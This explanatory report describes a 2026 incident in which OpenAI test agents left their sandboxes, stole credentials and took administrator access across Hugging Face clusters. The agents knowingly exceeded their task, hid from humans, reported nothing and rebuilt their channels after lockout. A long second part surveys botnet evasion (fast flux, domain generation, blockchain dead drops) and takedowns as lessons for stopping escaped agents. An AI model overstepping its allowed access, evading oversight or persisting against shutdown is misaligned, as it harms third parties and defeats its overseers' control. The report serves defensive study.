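Early on 11 July an agent extracted internal information, including credentials, from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. At 16:07 an agent ran its own command on one of Hugging Face's production servers, which run its live service. In under 13 hours the agents expanded their control from one small part of that system to administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together.

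During the attack, a few agents made themselves coordinators and assigned the others to separate "lanes". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time took part. Many recognised that they were not supposed to. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent told a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found at most six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

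The agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently related to the hacking tests. The agents therefore had far more access than they used, which fits METR's view of their goal.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, including their preparations in the Modal environment. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July.

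At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board suddenly stopped running. All 11 agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process killed the agents, but could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the shutdown cannot have been its deliberate response.

The attack slowed after it lost most of its organisers, but it continued because the remaining agents still had the stolen credentials and the board. Later that day they downloaded a private 731-megabyte file of CyberGym material, and shortly after midnight they copied source code through Hugging Face's internal network.

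### What the agents could afford to lose

To Hugging Face, the attack seemed to come from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", with command and control that kept moving between public services. Much of what the agents used was indeed disposable:

- **Sandboxes at OpenAI.** These sometimes crashed and reset in waves, and an agent's run ended when it had used up its budget. Agents kept backups of their notes on the board. The agent that started the board passed its findings to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed work by hundreds of others.
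- **The environment on Modal.** The agents used it to run commands and send requests to outside services. It belonged to one of Modal's customers, and Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform.
- **Accounts on public services.** With a leaked credential, the agents stored files in somebody else's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They also used public text-sharing sites and temporary network connections. On Hugging Face itself they turned a public dataset into a command-and-control channel for the hijacked servers.

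The agents needed the model to operate, and OpenAI's servers ran the inference for all of them throughout, so this was case (a). The chronology in OpenAI's report lists no theft of model weights. The main board, which 1,200 agents depended on, was also on OpenAI's systems.

Hugging Face and Modal could each block the agents only from its own systems. OpenAI could have stopped all the agents, but it did not know about the attack, and Hugging Face did not know whom to contact.

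### From lockout to shutdown

On 13 July Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, cut the agents off from its systems and contacted Modal about the hijacked environment. A few agents noticed. One told the board that a Hugging Face credential no longer worked. Another received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

The agents could still access OpenAI's systems. That same day, agents took control of the package store again, using a different flaw. A later group of agents found the message board and kept using it after 13 July. Hugging Face had contained the attack on its own systems, but the source of the attack was still running.

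On 16 July, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an attack by autonomous agents. The company had reported the attack to the police but still did not know which model was behind it. It could have been a commercial model tricked into misbehaving or an openly published one with no restrictions. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

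At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package store. Agents running a different internal model had regained administrator access with keys left over from the earlier activity. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 16:00 they had broken out of a container and taken over the machine it ran on. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

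On 20 July OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and realised that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this publicly a day later. Its shutdown took longer:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping ExploitGym runs and disabling the test |
| 20 July | Terminated six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that carried their messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had made; blocked ExploitGym from starting again |
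| By 23 July | Reported all work with the experimental model's family shut down, and locked away the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the experimental model and for models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family and shut it down |

The measures taken on 20 July removed the agents' footholds and their means of communication, but only stopping inference ensured that the model could not start again somewhere else. The checkpoint found on 29 July was running six days after OpenAI had reported the whole family shut down, and ten days after the alert. It had little traffic, and nothing suggests that it was attacking anyone. Even a company that controls all the servers running a model may not know everywhere it is running. OpenAI has since started building a tool that can find and halt test runs across the company.

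### A new kind of attacker, or a failure of isolation?

Hugging Face called the attack new before it knew the source, and said it matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting. OpenAI later called it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and advised other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), many people saw the attack as the "warning shot" that AI safety advocates had long worried about.

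METR's evidence is the best support for this reading. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agreed to disable the program it was supposed to break into, understanding that it would never get the program back. METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But the group was far from efficient. Agents got in each other's way, and they never found a general method of fooling the scorer during the period METR studied.

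Others see mostly familiar mistakes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws old lessons about isolating code and protecting credentials, and says the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, rather than its moves. Docker's *17,600 Actions* argues that a capable human could have combined the same weaknesses, but would not have tried so many routes or replaced failed ones so quickly. Docker sells software for running containers, so it has a commercial interest in treating the incident as a systems problem. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, is also unconvinced by explanations that look only at the model. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that got loose on the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI.

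Much evidence supports this second view. The agents shared a credential and a package store, and they began their break-in at Hugging Face with credentials that people had left in public. OpenAI had also removed most of the safeguards it uses in its products. In a test it built afterwards, agents with the scaffold and instructions from its coding product attacked forbidden systems less than 1% as often as agents with the simpler research set-up. OpenAI says the monitoring it now applies to models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But some of the weaknesses were unfamiliar, since the agents found several flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about.

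Poor isolation doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways that nobody intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

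Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, so the critics who call it an ordinary failure are right about the most direct remedy. But the agents' speed and persistence matter more to anyone trying to stop such agents after they escape. They rebuilt their message board within a day of the restart and spread through Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI did not stop the tests until 22 days after the port-sweep alert.

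Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could end the attack without outside help. A developer could not do that if the agents were running on downloaded weights. Perrigo reports a widespread view that openly published models are three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

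## How did botnets keep running while their machines changed?

Botnet operators cannot rely on any single machine, because the owner of a hijacked computer may turn it off or clean it at any time. In the simplest botnets, every infected machine contacted one fixed server for instructions. *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains* (Raghuprasad, 2026) calls this channel the most fragile part of a malware campaign, because anyone who identifies the server can ask its hosting company to cut it off. Over two decades, criminals have found several ways around this weakness, but all of them still leave defenders something to seize or block, although it is often harder to reach.

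### From a name to an address

Computers find each other by IP address, but people and programs mostly use domain names, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into addresses. When someone types in the name of an online shop, their computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that their internet provider usually runs. The resolver contacts the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of names with a given ending, such as .com. The registry's servers return the addresses of the shop's own name servers. The resolver then queries one of these and receives the IP address of the shop's website.

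Every answer comes with a time to live, the number of seconds the resolver may reuse it before checking again. The shop can move to a new machine and keep its name by editing a record on its name server. To change its name servers, the shop asks its registrar, the company that sold it the name, to pass the change to the registry.

### Single and double flux

Fast flux means changing the addresses behind a domain every few minutes. In its basic form, single flux, a criminal registers a domain and sets up its name server to choose from a large pool of hijacked machines. Each lookup returns a few of their addresses, with a short time to live. The visitor's computer connects to one of these machines, which forwards the request to a hidden server and relays the reply. When the time to live runs out, the next lookup returns different addresses. If an owner cleans one machine, the criminal loses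 one relay out of hundreds or thousands.

Holz, Gorecki and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks*, looked up a domain from a spam email in July 2007. They got five addresses, on home internet connections in the United States, Germany and Portugal. Ten minutes later they got five new ones. Over seven weeks they saw 18,214 addresses behind 33 such domains. Fast flux was less reliable than ordinary hosting, since about 4% of lookups of these domains failed, against 0.01% for well-known sites.

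Blocking addresses achieves little here, but the domain and the hidden server change far less often than the relays. A registrar can suspend the domain, and an internet provider with a relay on its network can locate the hidden server by watching the relay's traffic. There may also be fewer operations than domains. CircleID (2008) reported that a handful of botnets lay behind nearly 1,000 fast-flux domains.

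Under single flux, defenders can also go after the domain's name servers, but double flux rotates those too. The *SSAC Advisory on Fast Flux Hosting and DNS* (2008), from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, describes how. The criminal's software keeps changing the name servers' addresses in the registration records, commonly with a time to live of one to three minutes. The new addresses belong to hijacked machines that only forward lookups to another hidden machine, which has the list of website relays and replies directly to the resolver. An investigator who starts from the domain therefore has a few minutes to act before both the name servers and the website relays have changed.

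Double flux needs constant changes to the registration records, and registrars can refuse or delay them. In 2008, some registrars already checked who was requesting a change, blocked automated changes or set a minimum time to live, such as 30 minutes. ICANN's advisers also suggested limiting how often a customer could change name servers, and freezing a suspect domain's name servers while investigators recorded further attempts to change them. But no policy required registrars to respond to complaints in a particular way. Court orders often took days or weeks, while the average phishing site lasted about four days.

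### A score for suspicious domains

Large legitimate websites also return several addresses and change them often. Many use a content delivery network (CDN), a service that keeps copies of its customers' sites on servers around the world and directs each visitor to a nearby one. CDNs set a short time to live so that they can quickly redirect visitors from a broken or overloaded server. A defender who blocked every domain whose addresses change often would block much of the ordinary web.

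Holz and colleagues looked for a difference that criminals would find hard to remove. A CDN chooses where to put its servers, and the researchers found that its addresses tended to belong to one autonomous system, a network under one organisation's management. A criminal has to use whatever machines he can hijack, and these are scattered across many internet providers. From 128 fast-flux domains and 5,803 legitimate ones, the researchers derived a formula:

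score = 1.32 × (number of addresses) + 18.54 × (number of networks)

A score above 142.38 flags the domain. The researchers also included the number of name servers in the score, but its weight came out as zero. They considered only domains with a time to live under 30 minutes, and looked up each one twice, waiting for the time to live to expire in between.

Suppose the two lookups return 10 addresses in 8 networks. The score is 13.2 + 148.3 = 161.5, so the formula flags the domain. If all 10 addresses are in one network, the score is 13.2 + 18.5 = 31.7, and the formula doesn't flag it. An extra network adds as much to the score as 14 extra addresses, so a domain with all its machines in one network would need 94 addresses to cross the threshold. The second lookup is important because one lookup may not return enough addresses and networks to flag a domain. The first five addresses from the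 July 2007 spam domain were in four networks, which gives a score of 80.8, below the threshold.

The formula classified 99.98% of the test domains correctly, but those were websites from 2007. CERT.hr (2019), Croatia's national computer emergency team, warns that the formula usually flags CDNs by mistake, although Holz and colleagues reported almost no such errors. The results may differ because CDNs do, since one with servers inside many internet providers' networks would score much like a botnet. Holz and colleagues advised adjusting the weights periodically as criminals adapted. A high score today is a good reason to investigate a domain, but not enough to block it automatically.

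### Fast flux today

In April 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada and New Zealand called fast flux a national security threat. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners' *Fast Flux* (2025) names Hive and Nefilim ransomware attacks among its uses, along with the Russian hacking group Gamaredon. The agencies address much of their advice to internet providers and to companies that offer protective DNS, meaning resolvers that refuse to connect customers to known malicious domains. They ask these providers to:

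- look for domains that go through tens or hundreds of addresses a day, change address every three to five minutes, or resolve to an inconsistent spread of locations;
- block these domains, or redirect their traffic to a sinkhole, a server run by defenders, to learn which customers' machines carry the malware;
- share what they find quickly, because most of the malicious activity happens within a few days of a domain's first use;
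- take reasonable steps, such as listing known CDNs as exceptions, to avoid blocking legitimate sites.

The agencies also tell organisations not to assume that their protective DNS provider does this. They acknowledge that quickly distinguishing malicious fast flux from legitimate activity is still difficult, 17 years after the first detection score.

Criminals can now rent fast flux by subscription instead of running their own botnet, and a phisher only has to point a domain at the service. *Silent Push Tracks a Mass Phishing Operation Through Fast Flux* (Kelly, 2026) describes how the security company Silent Push bought one of these services to study it from the inside. With what they learned, the researchers found thousands of live phishing domains in a single query, including those of a large campaign built around Canadian banks. Kelly considers the domain the only durable weak point,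 but blocking it can be slow because it depends on registrars, registries or courts. She also thinks most defenders would find this operation nearly impossible to detect, though Silent Push sells fast-flux detection and has a commercial interest in that view.

### Thousands of possible domains

A domain-generation algorithm makes it much harder to cut off a botnet by seizing its domain. The malware computes a long list of random-looking domain names from a seed, a number it shares with its operator, and usually computes a new list at regular intervals. The operator computes the same list and registers one or two of the names shortly before they are needed. Infected machines try the names until one leads to a server.

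If the algorithm produces 1,000 domain names a day, the operator has to register only one, but defenders who want to keep the operator out by registering the names themselves need all 1,000, and another 1,000 the next day. According to *Intercepting Hail Hydra* (2020), stopping a botnet this way for a single day typically takes thousands of registrations. Blocklists don't solve the problem either. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (2012) points out that somebody has to discover each domain, often by hand, before it can be added to the list.

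But every infected machine carries the algorithm, so defenders can extract it and work out the future names. They can then block the names in advance, or register some and wait for infected machines to make contact. By 2022 a public archive held generated names from more than 80 malware families, according to *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022). Most of the generated names do not exist, so infected machines also make many failed lookups while searching for a working domain. *FANCI* (Schüppen, Teubert and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that detects infected machines from these failed lookups.

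### Control without a centre

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass commands directly to one another, so there is no central server to seize. Sality, which appeared in 2003, worked this way for most of its life. Each machine kept a list of other infected machines it could reach over the internet. According to CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), each machine checked every 40 minutes whether those on its list still responded, and eventually dropped those that did not.

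Removing a few machines barely affects such a network, but defenders can join it. Sality accepted any reachable machine that responded correctly, without checking who ran it, so defenders could remove genuine entries from the lists and insert their own sinkholes. CrowdStrike and its partners did this in August 2026. Defenders could isolate the infected machines this way, but could not simply send them a program to remove the malware, because the machines checked new programs for the operator's cryptographic signature.

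Sality also relied on ordinary websites. Its operator often distributed new programs by sending out links to files hosted on them. The Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that US authorities seized domains linked to the botnet, while European police acted against others.

### Messages in public places

Some operators leave instructions on a public service that defenders cannot easily shut down. Investigators call this a dead drop. The message is often just the current address of the control server. If defenders seize that server, the operator sets up another and posts its address.

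Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, hid such directions in the titles of Google Calendar events. Infoblox's *DNS as C2 in Noir, An AI-Developed Crypto Wallet Drainer* (2026) describes malware, probably written with AI, that steals cryptocurrency and gets its directions from text stored in DNS records. Google can delete a calendar event, and a registrar can suspend a domain. Companies can sometimes block a whole technique by changing how their services work. For example, Raghuprasad recounts how criminals disguised their traffic as visits to reputable websites on the same CDN until the major cloud companies largely stopped this by enforcing stricter routing rules.

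A control address stored on a blockchain is harder to remove because many independent computers keep copies of this public ledger, and nobody can delete an entry. In *Smargaft Harnesses EtherHiding for Stealthy C2 Hosting* (2024), Alex.Turing and Acey9 describe a botnet that kept its control address in a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain. In *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026), Chainalysis, which sells blockchain-tracing tools, counts more than 15 campaigns that use similar methods. It reports a 440% rise since the release of powerful Chinese open models that place no restrictions on writing malicious code. The timing is consistent with the models having caused the rise but does not establish that they did.

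Even a permanent message is useless to the operator if the server it points to is gone, and defenders can seize that server. They can also read the ledger, although the operator may have encrypted the message. Raghuprasad recommends looking for unusual requests to blockchain services, which few office computers have reason to contact. Glassworm's operators prepared for losses by combining a blockchain, the calendar, the BitTorrent file-sharing network and rented servers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) explains that its team had to disrupt all four at once because the operators could have used any surviving channel to rebuild the others.

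### How an agent differs

An agent that works through rented containers has the same advantage as a fast-flux network, because the machines its victims can see keep changing. The agent also has shared dependencies behind its containers, above all its access to a model, much as a fast-flux network has a domain and a hidden server behind its relays.

The agent may not need a domain, though. Fast-flux operators use one so that victims or infected machines can find them, but an agent's containers can make outgoing connections without one. The Holz score and much of the 2025 advice depend on DNS answers, so they would miss such an agent unless it also ran a website or control server under a domain name. Even then, ten instances rented from one cloud company might all be in the same network and score only 31.7.

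Agents can also change their methods in ways that fixed malware cannot. Once defenders have extracted a domain-generation algorithm, they can predict the domains it will generate. Sality's protocol had the same flaws for 20 years because its operator had no practical way to update it. Human operators can write new versions, as Glassworm's did when they moved it from JavaScript to Rust to Zig in a little over a year. But an infected machine that has lost every control channel cannot receive a new version.

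An agent can write its own replacement as long as its scaffold and inference still work. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they began using folder names after the clean-up. No operator had to send them an update, and defenders had no algorithm they could use to predict the change.

Scattered copies still need to find the new channel. This was easy for OpenAI's agents because they all used the same package store. Copies spread across several cloud companies might have to agree on a meeting place in advance, and defenders could then find it in the notes of any copy they captured. Copies of one model might also think of the same place independently. In that case, defenders with access to the model could run it to see where it looks first.

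A copy that runs its own model, as in cases (b) and (c), could keep looking for a way to reconnect after defenders cut it off from every other copy.

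## What stopped botnets, and for how long?

Defenders have often silenced a botnet within hours, but its operators returned within weeks or months. Most of the lasting takedowns closed every route by which infected machines could get new instructions. Arresting the operators also helped, where police could reach them.

### Disconnecting a host, registering the domains

McColo, a Californian web host, rented servers to the operators of several of the largest spam botnets. In November 2008, after a Washington Post reporter gathered evidence of this, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. They needed no court order, because McColo was their customer. Spam worldwide fell by about two-thirds. But *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) recounts that spam climbed back to its usual level as the botnets moved to other hosts. If infected machines found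 their control server through a domain, the operator only had to point the domain at a new server.

Seizing domains avoids that problem but depends on the registrars that sell them. In 2009 police and security companies took over the domains of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines. Its operators then bribed a registrar to hand control back.

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, was a much bigger job because its later versions generated 50,000 possible domains a day. A working group of security companies, researchers and domain registries extracted the algorithm that generated the domains and, with help from registries worldwide, registered or blocked each day's names in advance. The operators never regained control through the domains, but in April 2009 they sent new software to some machines through a peer-to-peer fallback. The group had no way to clean the infected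 machines, and many stayed infected for years.

### What the seizures missed

Nadji and colleagues built a tool, rza, to measure how much of a botnet's control system survived a takedown. It starts with the domains that defenders seized and finds the IP addresses they pointed to in the week before the takedown. It can look these up in passive DNS, a stored history of which domains led to which addresses. It then lists every other domain that pointed to the same addresses. Domains are cheaper than servers, so an operator who keeps changing domains tends to point them to the same few servers.

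Some domains on such a list belong to innocent websites that share a server with criminal ones. The researchers therefore identified the domains that known malware had contacted and, separately, those that a scoring system rated as probably malicious. They also ran the malware in a laboratory while making its control servers appear offline. If a program kept trying new addresses when run for twice as long, it was probably generating domains or searching for peers.

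They then compared how busy the domains were over the 14 days around the takedown:

improvement ratio = (median daily lookups of the domains rza found) ÷ (median daily lookups of the domains defenders took over)

A ratio above 1 suggests that the takedown missed domains that infected machines were using.

| Takedown | Ratio for domains contacted by known malware | Ratio for domains rated probably malicious |
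|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, September 2011 | 0.91 | 5.69 |
| One Zeus botnet, March 2012 | 0.98 | 3.92 |
| 3322.org, September 2012 | 13.82 | 18.96 |

The last of these was the least complete. Microsoft had won control of the name server for 3322.org, a service whose subdomains the Nitol botnet used. Microsoft sent the subdomains it considered malicious to a sinkhole, but criminals had many other domains on the same servers. In the Zeus case, Microsoft also seems to have taken over domains that another group of defenders was already sinkholing, because traffic to that group's sinkhole dropped.

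The ratios are based on lookups rather than machines, and the ratings in the last column can be wrong. Still, seizing every domain on the same servers would have been worse. In the 3322.org case, only 6% of those domains looked malicious, even by the researchers' own criteria.

Nadji and colleagues ran the tool rza on 45 botnets active in April 2013 and judged that defenders could disable 42 of them by taking down their domains alone. Those 42 had either no fallback or a fixed list of spare domains. Of the other three, two generated new domains and one had a peer-to-peer fallback. This prediction comes from laboratory runs rather than actual takedowns, but it suggests that most operators at the time had not prepared for a thorough takedown.

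Legal authority was often harder to get than technical knowledge. A company that wanted to disable a botnet's domains had to negotiate with several registrars, pay for court proceedings, or both. Nadji and colleagues proposed a faster process, modelled on the arbitration that ICANN requires for trademark disputes over domains. The trademark system handled more than 2,500 cases in its first year.

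### Breaking up peer-to-peer botnets

To stop a botnet that has no central server, defenders can replace the entries in the infected machines' peer lists with sinkholes, but they also have to block any fallback. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) tested small-scale attacks on all four families of peer-to-peer botnet active in 2012. Kelihos and ZeroAccess were vulnerable, but Sality and a version of Zeus later known as GameOver Zeus were highly resilient.

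Sality's machines rated each peer's reputation and did not normally replace a highly rated peer with a newcomer. Zeus machines blocked any address that contacted them too often. A Zeus machine that had gone a week without an update and could not find working peers tried a list of 1,000 generated domains that changed weekly. Rossow and colleagues concluded that sinkholing Zeus would work only temporarily unless defenders also dealt with those domains.

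Even finding all the machines was difficult. The usual method was to crawl the network, asking each machine for a list of its peers and then contacting them. But 60% to 87% of the machines on these lists were behind firewalls or similar barriers, where a crawler could not reach them. The researchers also planted fake members, called sensors, and waited for infected machines to contact them. Comparing the two methods, they found that crawling could underestimate a botnet's size by a factor of about 100.

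In June 2014 the FBI and partners in other countries attacked the GameOver Zeus botnet's peer lists and fallback domains at the same time, with authority from a US court. Six weeks later the Department of Justice reported that nearly all the active infected machines were no longer under the criminals' control, and that the number of infected machines had fallen by 31%. By then criminals were spreading a new version that didn't use the peer-to-peer network, but they had to infect machines all over again. US prosecutors charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he remained free in Russia.

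Defenders attacked Kelihos's peer lists several times, which allows a rare comparison between takedowns with and without an arrest. After they sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, the operators released a third with a similar design. Lemos (2013), in *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*, listed Kelihos among the botnets that kept recovering. In 2017 defenders used the same kind of technique again, but Spanish police also arrested the operator, Peter Levashov, and Kelihos did not return. The arrest was the most obvious difference, though one case is not enough to show how much arrests matter in general.

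Sality lasted until 31 August 2026. CrowdStrike first targeted the machines reachable from the internet, since these held the network together. Machines behind firewalls lost their peer lists when they next contacted a sinkhole. The operation cut off more than 15,000 infected machines. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) gives a figure of one million, but CircleID points out that this was the botnet's peak size.

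The authorities announced no arrest in the Sality case, and the machines are still infected. Many carry a program that watches for cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard and replaces them with the operator's own, so it can keep stealing without new orders. The Department of Justice says that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, is working with internet providers to find and notify the victims. Rossow and colleagues warned that other malware Sality had already installed might restore contact, so there is some risk that the botnet will recover until the machines are clean.

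### Seizing servers and removing the malware

Avalanche was a criminal hosting network that used double flux to protect about 20 kinds of malware. After more than four years of investigation, authorities from 30 countries acted together on 30 November 2016. They arrested five people, seized 39 servers, and seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains. The network did not come back, but many of the domains were names that the malware would generate in future, so defenders had to block more every year.

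Police who control a botnet's servers can sometimes use them to clean the infected machines. Rossow and colleagues had suggested this in 2013, while noting that many people considered it unethical to change software on victims' computers because of the damage it might do. Two later operations went ahead:

- **Emotet (January 2021).** German investigators had been working on Emotet, which installed other criminals' malware, since 2018. Police in eight countries took over its servers, and Germany's federal police sent infected machines an update that removed the malware that April. Emotet reappeared in November, when machines infected with another botnet, TrickBot, began to install it. The takedown had lasted almost ten months.
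- **Qakbot (August 2023).** With court approval, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which told the infected machines to download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 such machines. It made no arrests, and Microsoft saw a small new Qakbot campaign in December. US prosecutors later alleged that the leader had switched to other ways of breaking into companies.

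Cleaning the machines forced Emotet's operators to start again with new victims, but they still had their skills, their code and their contacts with other criminals. They could rebuild quickly through machines already infected with TrickBot.

Glupteba, a botnet of about a million Windows machines, could recover from the loss of its control servers because infected machines would look for a new server address in Bitcoin transactions. Google disrupted the servers in December 2021 and sued the alleged operators in a US court. It later reported a 78% fall in infected machines. But the operators could still post new addresses on the blockchain, and by June 2022 they were running a new campaign.

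### Operation Endgame

European and North American police now plan for botnets to come back. Their continuing campaign, Operation Endgame, targets malware that gives criminals their first access to a victim's computer. Its developers often rent it to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. According to *Operation Endgame continues* (Eurojust, 2026), judicial authorities began to coordinate in 2022 through Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and the first public action followed in 2024.

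| Phase | Main targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Several botnets | Four arrests and 16 searches |
| May 2025 | New malware and successors to earlier targets | About 300 servers and 650 domains; 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | 1,025 servers; one arrest |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey and StealC | 326 servers and 142 domains; €41 million in cryptocurrency frozen |
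| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader and StealC | 235 servers and 257 domains |

The figures for the first four phases come from Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, and those for the last from Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. They measure what police did, not how much crime fell as a result. Some targets recovered. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* mentions that DanaBot, an earlier target, had resurfaced. In June 2026, *Operation Endgame*, from the Dutch police (Politie), described Amadey and StealC as "taken down again". Five months later, police dismantled another 102 StealC servers.

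Police in the campaign also used a database seized in the first phase to identify customers of a botnet called Smokeloader, then arrested or questioned some of them. In June 2026 police cleaned 14,971 hacked websites that SocGholish had been using to infect visitors.

### Lumma, Glassworm and other recent cases

Lumma Stealer, which hundreds of criminals used to steal passwords and cryptocurrency, recovered unusually fast from a takedown in May 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports that a US court order allowed the company to seize, suspend or block about 2,300 domains. Microsoft had identified more than 394,000 infected Windows computers over the previous two months.

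Sources differ on how much of Lumma's core the authorities seized. Microsoft announced that the Department of Justice had seized Lumma's central command structure. SC Media's *Lumma infostealer recovers from global clampdown* reports that the authorities failed to seize the central server, which let the operators start rebuilding immediately. Lumma's recovery fits SC Media's report better. The security company Trend Micro (2025) found that the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level over June and July.

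Lumma suffered more when somebody published the identities of its alleged core members that autumn than when it lost 2,300 domains. Trend Micro (2025) saw a marked decline in activity as customers moved to rival products, including StealC. Much of the crime probably continued with different software. The decline lasted at least a few weeks, but Lumma was growing again by late October.

The Glassworm takedown of 26 May 2026 avoided the gap that may have let Lumma survive. CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation hit all four of the botnet's control channels at 14:00 UTC, and infected machines began to contact a CrowdStrike server instead. CrowdStrike presented the operation as proof that defenders can act without years of judicial process. About two weeks later, the security company Socket found similar malware that also took its instructions from the Solana blockchain, according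 to Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions* (2026). Socket attributed it to Glassworm's developer with medium confidence.

Koi's *GlassWorm Goes Native* describes how the operators returned after a few quiet weeks in autumn 2025, posting a new server address from the same blockchain wallet. The 2026 takedown cut them off from the machines they had already infected. But nobody had arrested the developer, who could still write new malware and look for new victims.

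In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted four botnets made up of more than three million routers, cameras and similar devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). The growth of one of them, Kimwolf, had already slowed after a security company disclosed the weakness it exploited, but rivals had copied its method and were competing for the same devices. Seizing a botnet's control servers leaves its devices vulnerable to other criminals until their owners or manufacturers fix them.

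### What made the difference

These cases are hard to compare because defenders measured them differently, using spam volumes, lookups, infected machines or customers' accounts. Defenders also choose their targets, and may attack the best-protected botnets only when they have unusually good plans. Still, some patterns are fairly clear.

For a takedown to last, it seems close to essential to map the whole control system first and then cut every part at once. McColo's disconnection left the botnets' domains working, the 3322.org seizure missed most of the lookups, and Lumma's operators apparently kept a server to rebuild from. The planners of the GameOver Zeus and Avalanche takedowns accounted for the fallbacks, and neither network recovered in its old form.

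Even a complete takedown may not stop the people running a botnet, as the Glassworm case suggests. Arrests can stop them, but many operators live in countries that will not extradite them. Cleaning infected machines mostly protects victims and prevents the operators from restarting quickly. Even then a botnet can return, as Emotet did through access to another botnet's machines.

Supporters of frequent takedowns argue that even a brief disruption is worthwhile because it raises criminals' costs. Operation Endgame's organisers speak of adding "friction". In Computer Weekly's *Microsoft raises posse to target dangerous Lumma malware*, Steven Masada of Microsoft said the Lumma action was meant to slow attacks, make them less effective and cut off income. This is plausible, because operators who lose their servers have to rent new ones, win back customers and infect more machines, and customers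 may wonder whether the police now have their names.

The evidence for lasting harm to the criminals' business is weaker. Lumma's dip was small and short, and StealC still had enough servers to be targeted again five months later. A takedown that takes years to prepare and works for two months achieves little for the effort if it happens only once. It makes more sense as part of a series, because investigators can reuse their contacts, legal procedures and knowledge of the targets. Operation Endgame's second phase came a year after its first, but later phases followed at intervals of five to seven months.

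### Does the same apply to AI agents?

Botnet takedowns are a useful model for stopping agents whose copies depend on shared accounts, servers or communication channels. As with botnets, defenders would need to find those dependencies and cut them all at the same time. But agents differ from botnets in ways that make some parts of this work harder and others easier.

Arrests may be less effective against AI agents than against botnets. Nobody had ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so police could not have stopped them by catching a ringleader. Even when a criminal does direct an agent, arresting that person might not stop it. A botnet that loses its operator usually keeps following its last instructions, but an agent could choose new targets and find new machines for as long as it had inference and a way to pay.

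Agents can also redesign their methods faster than botnet developers can. Glassworm's developer apparently needed about two weeks to return with new malware, and GameOver Zeus's successor took more than a month to appear. OpenAI's agents replaced their message board within a day of the restart, so a defender who cut one channel and waited a week to deal with the next would be far too late.

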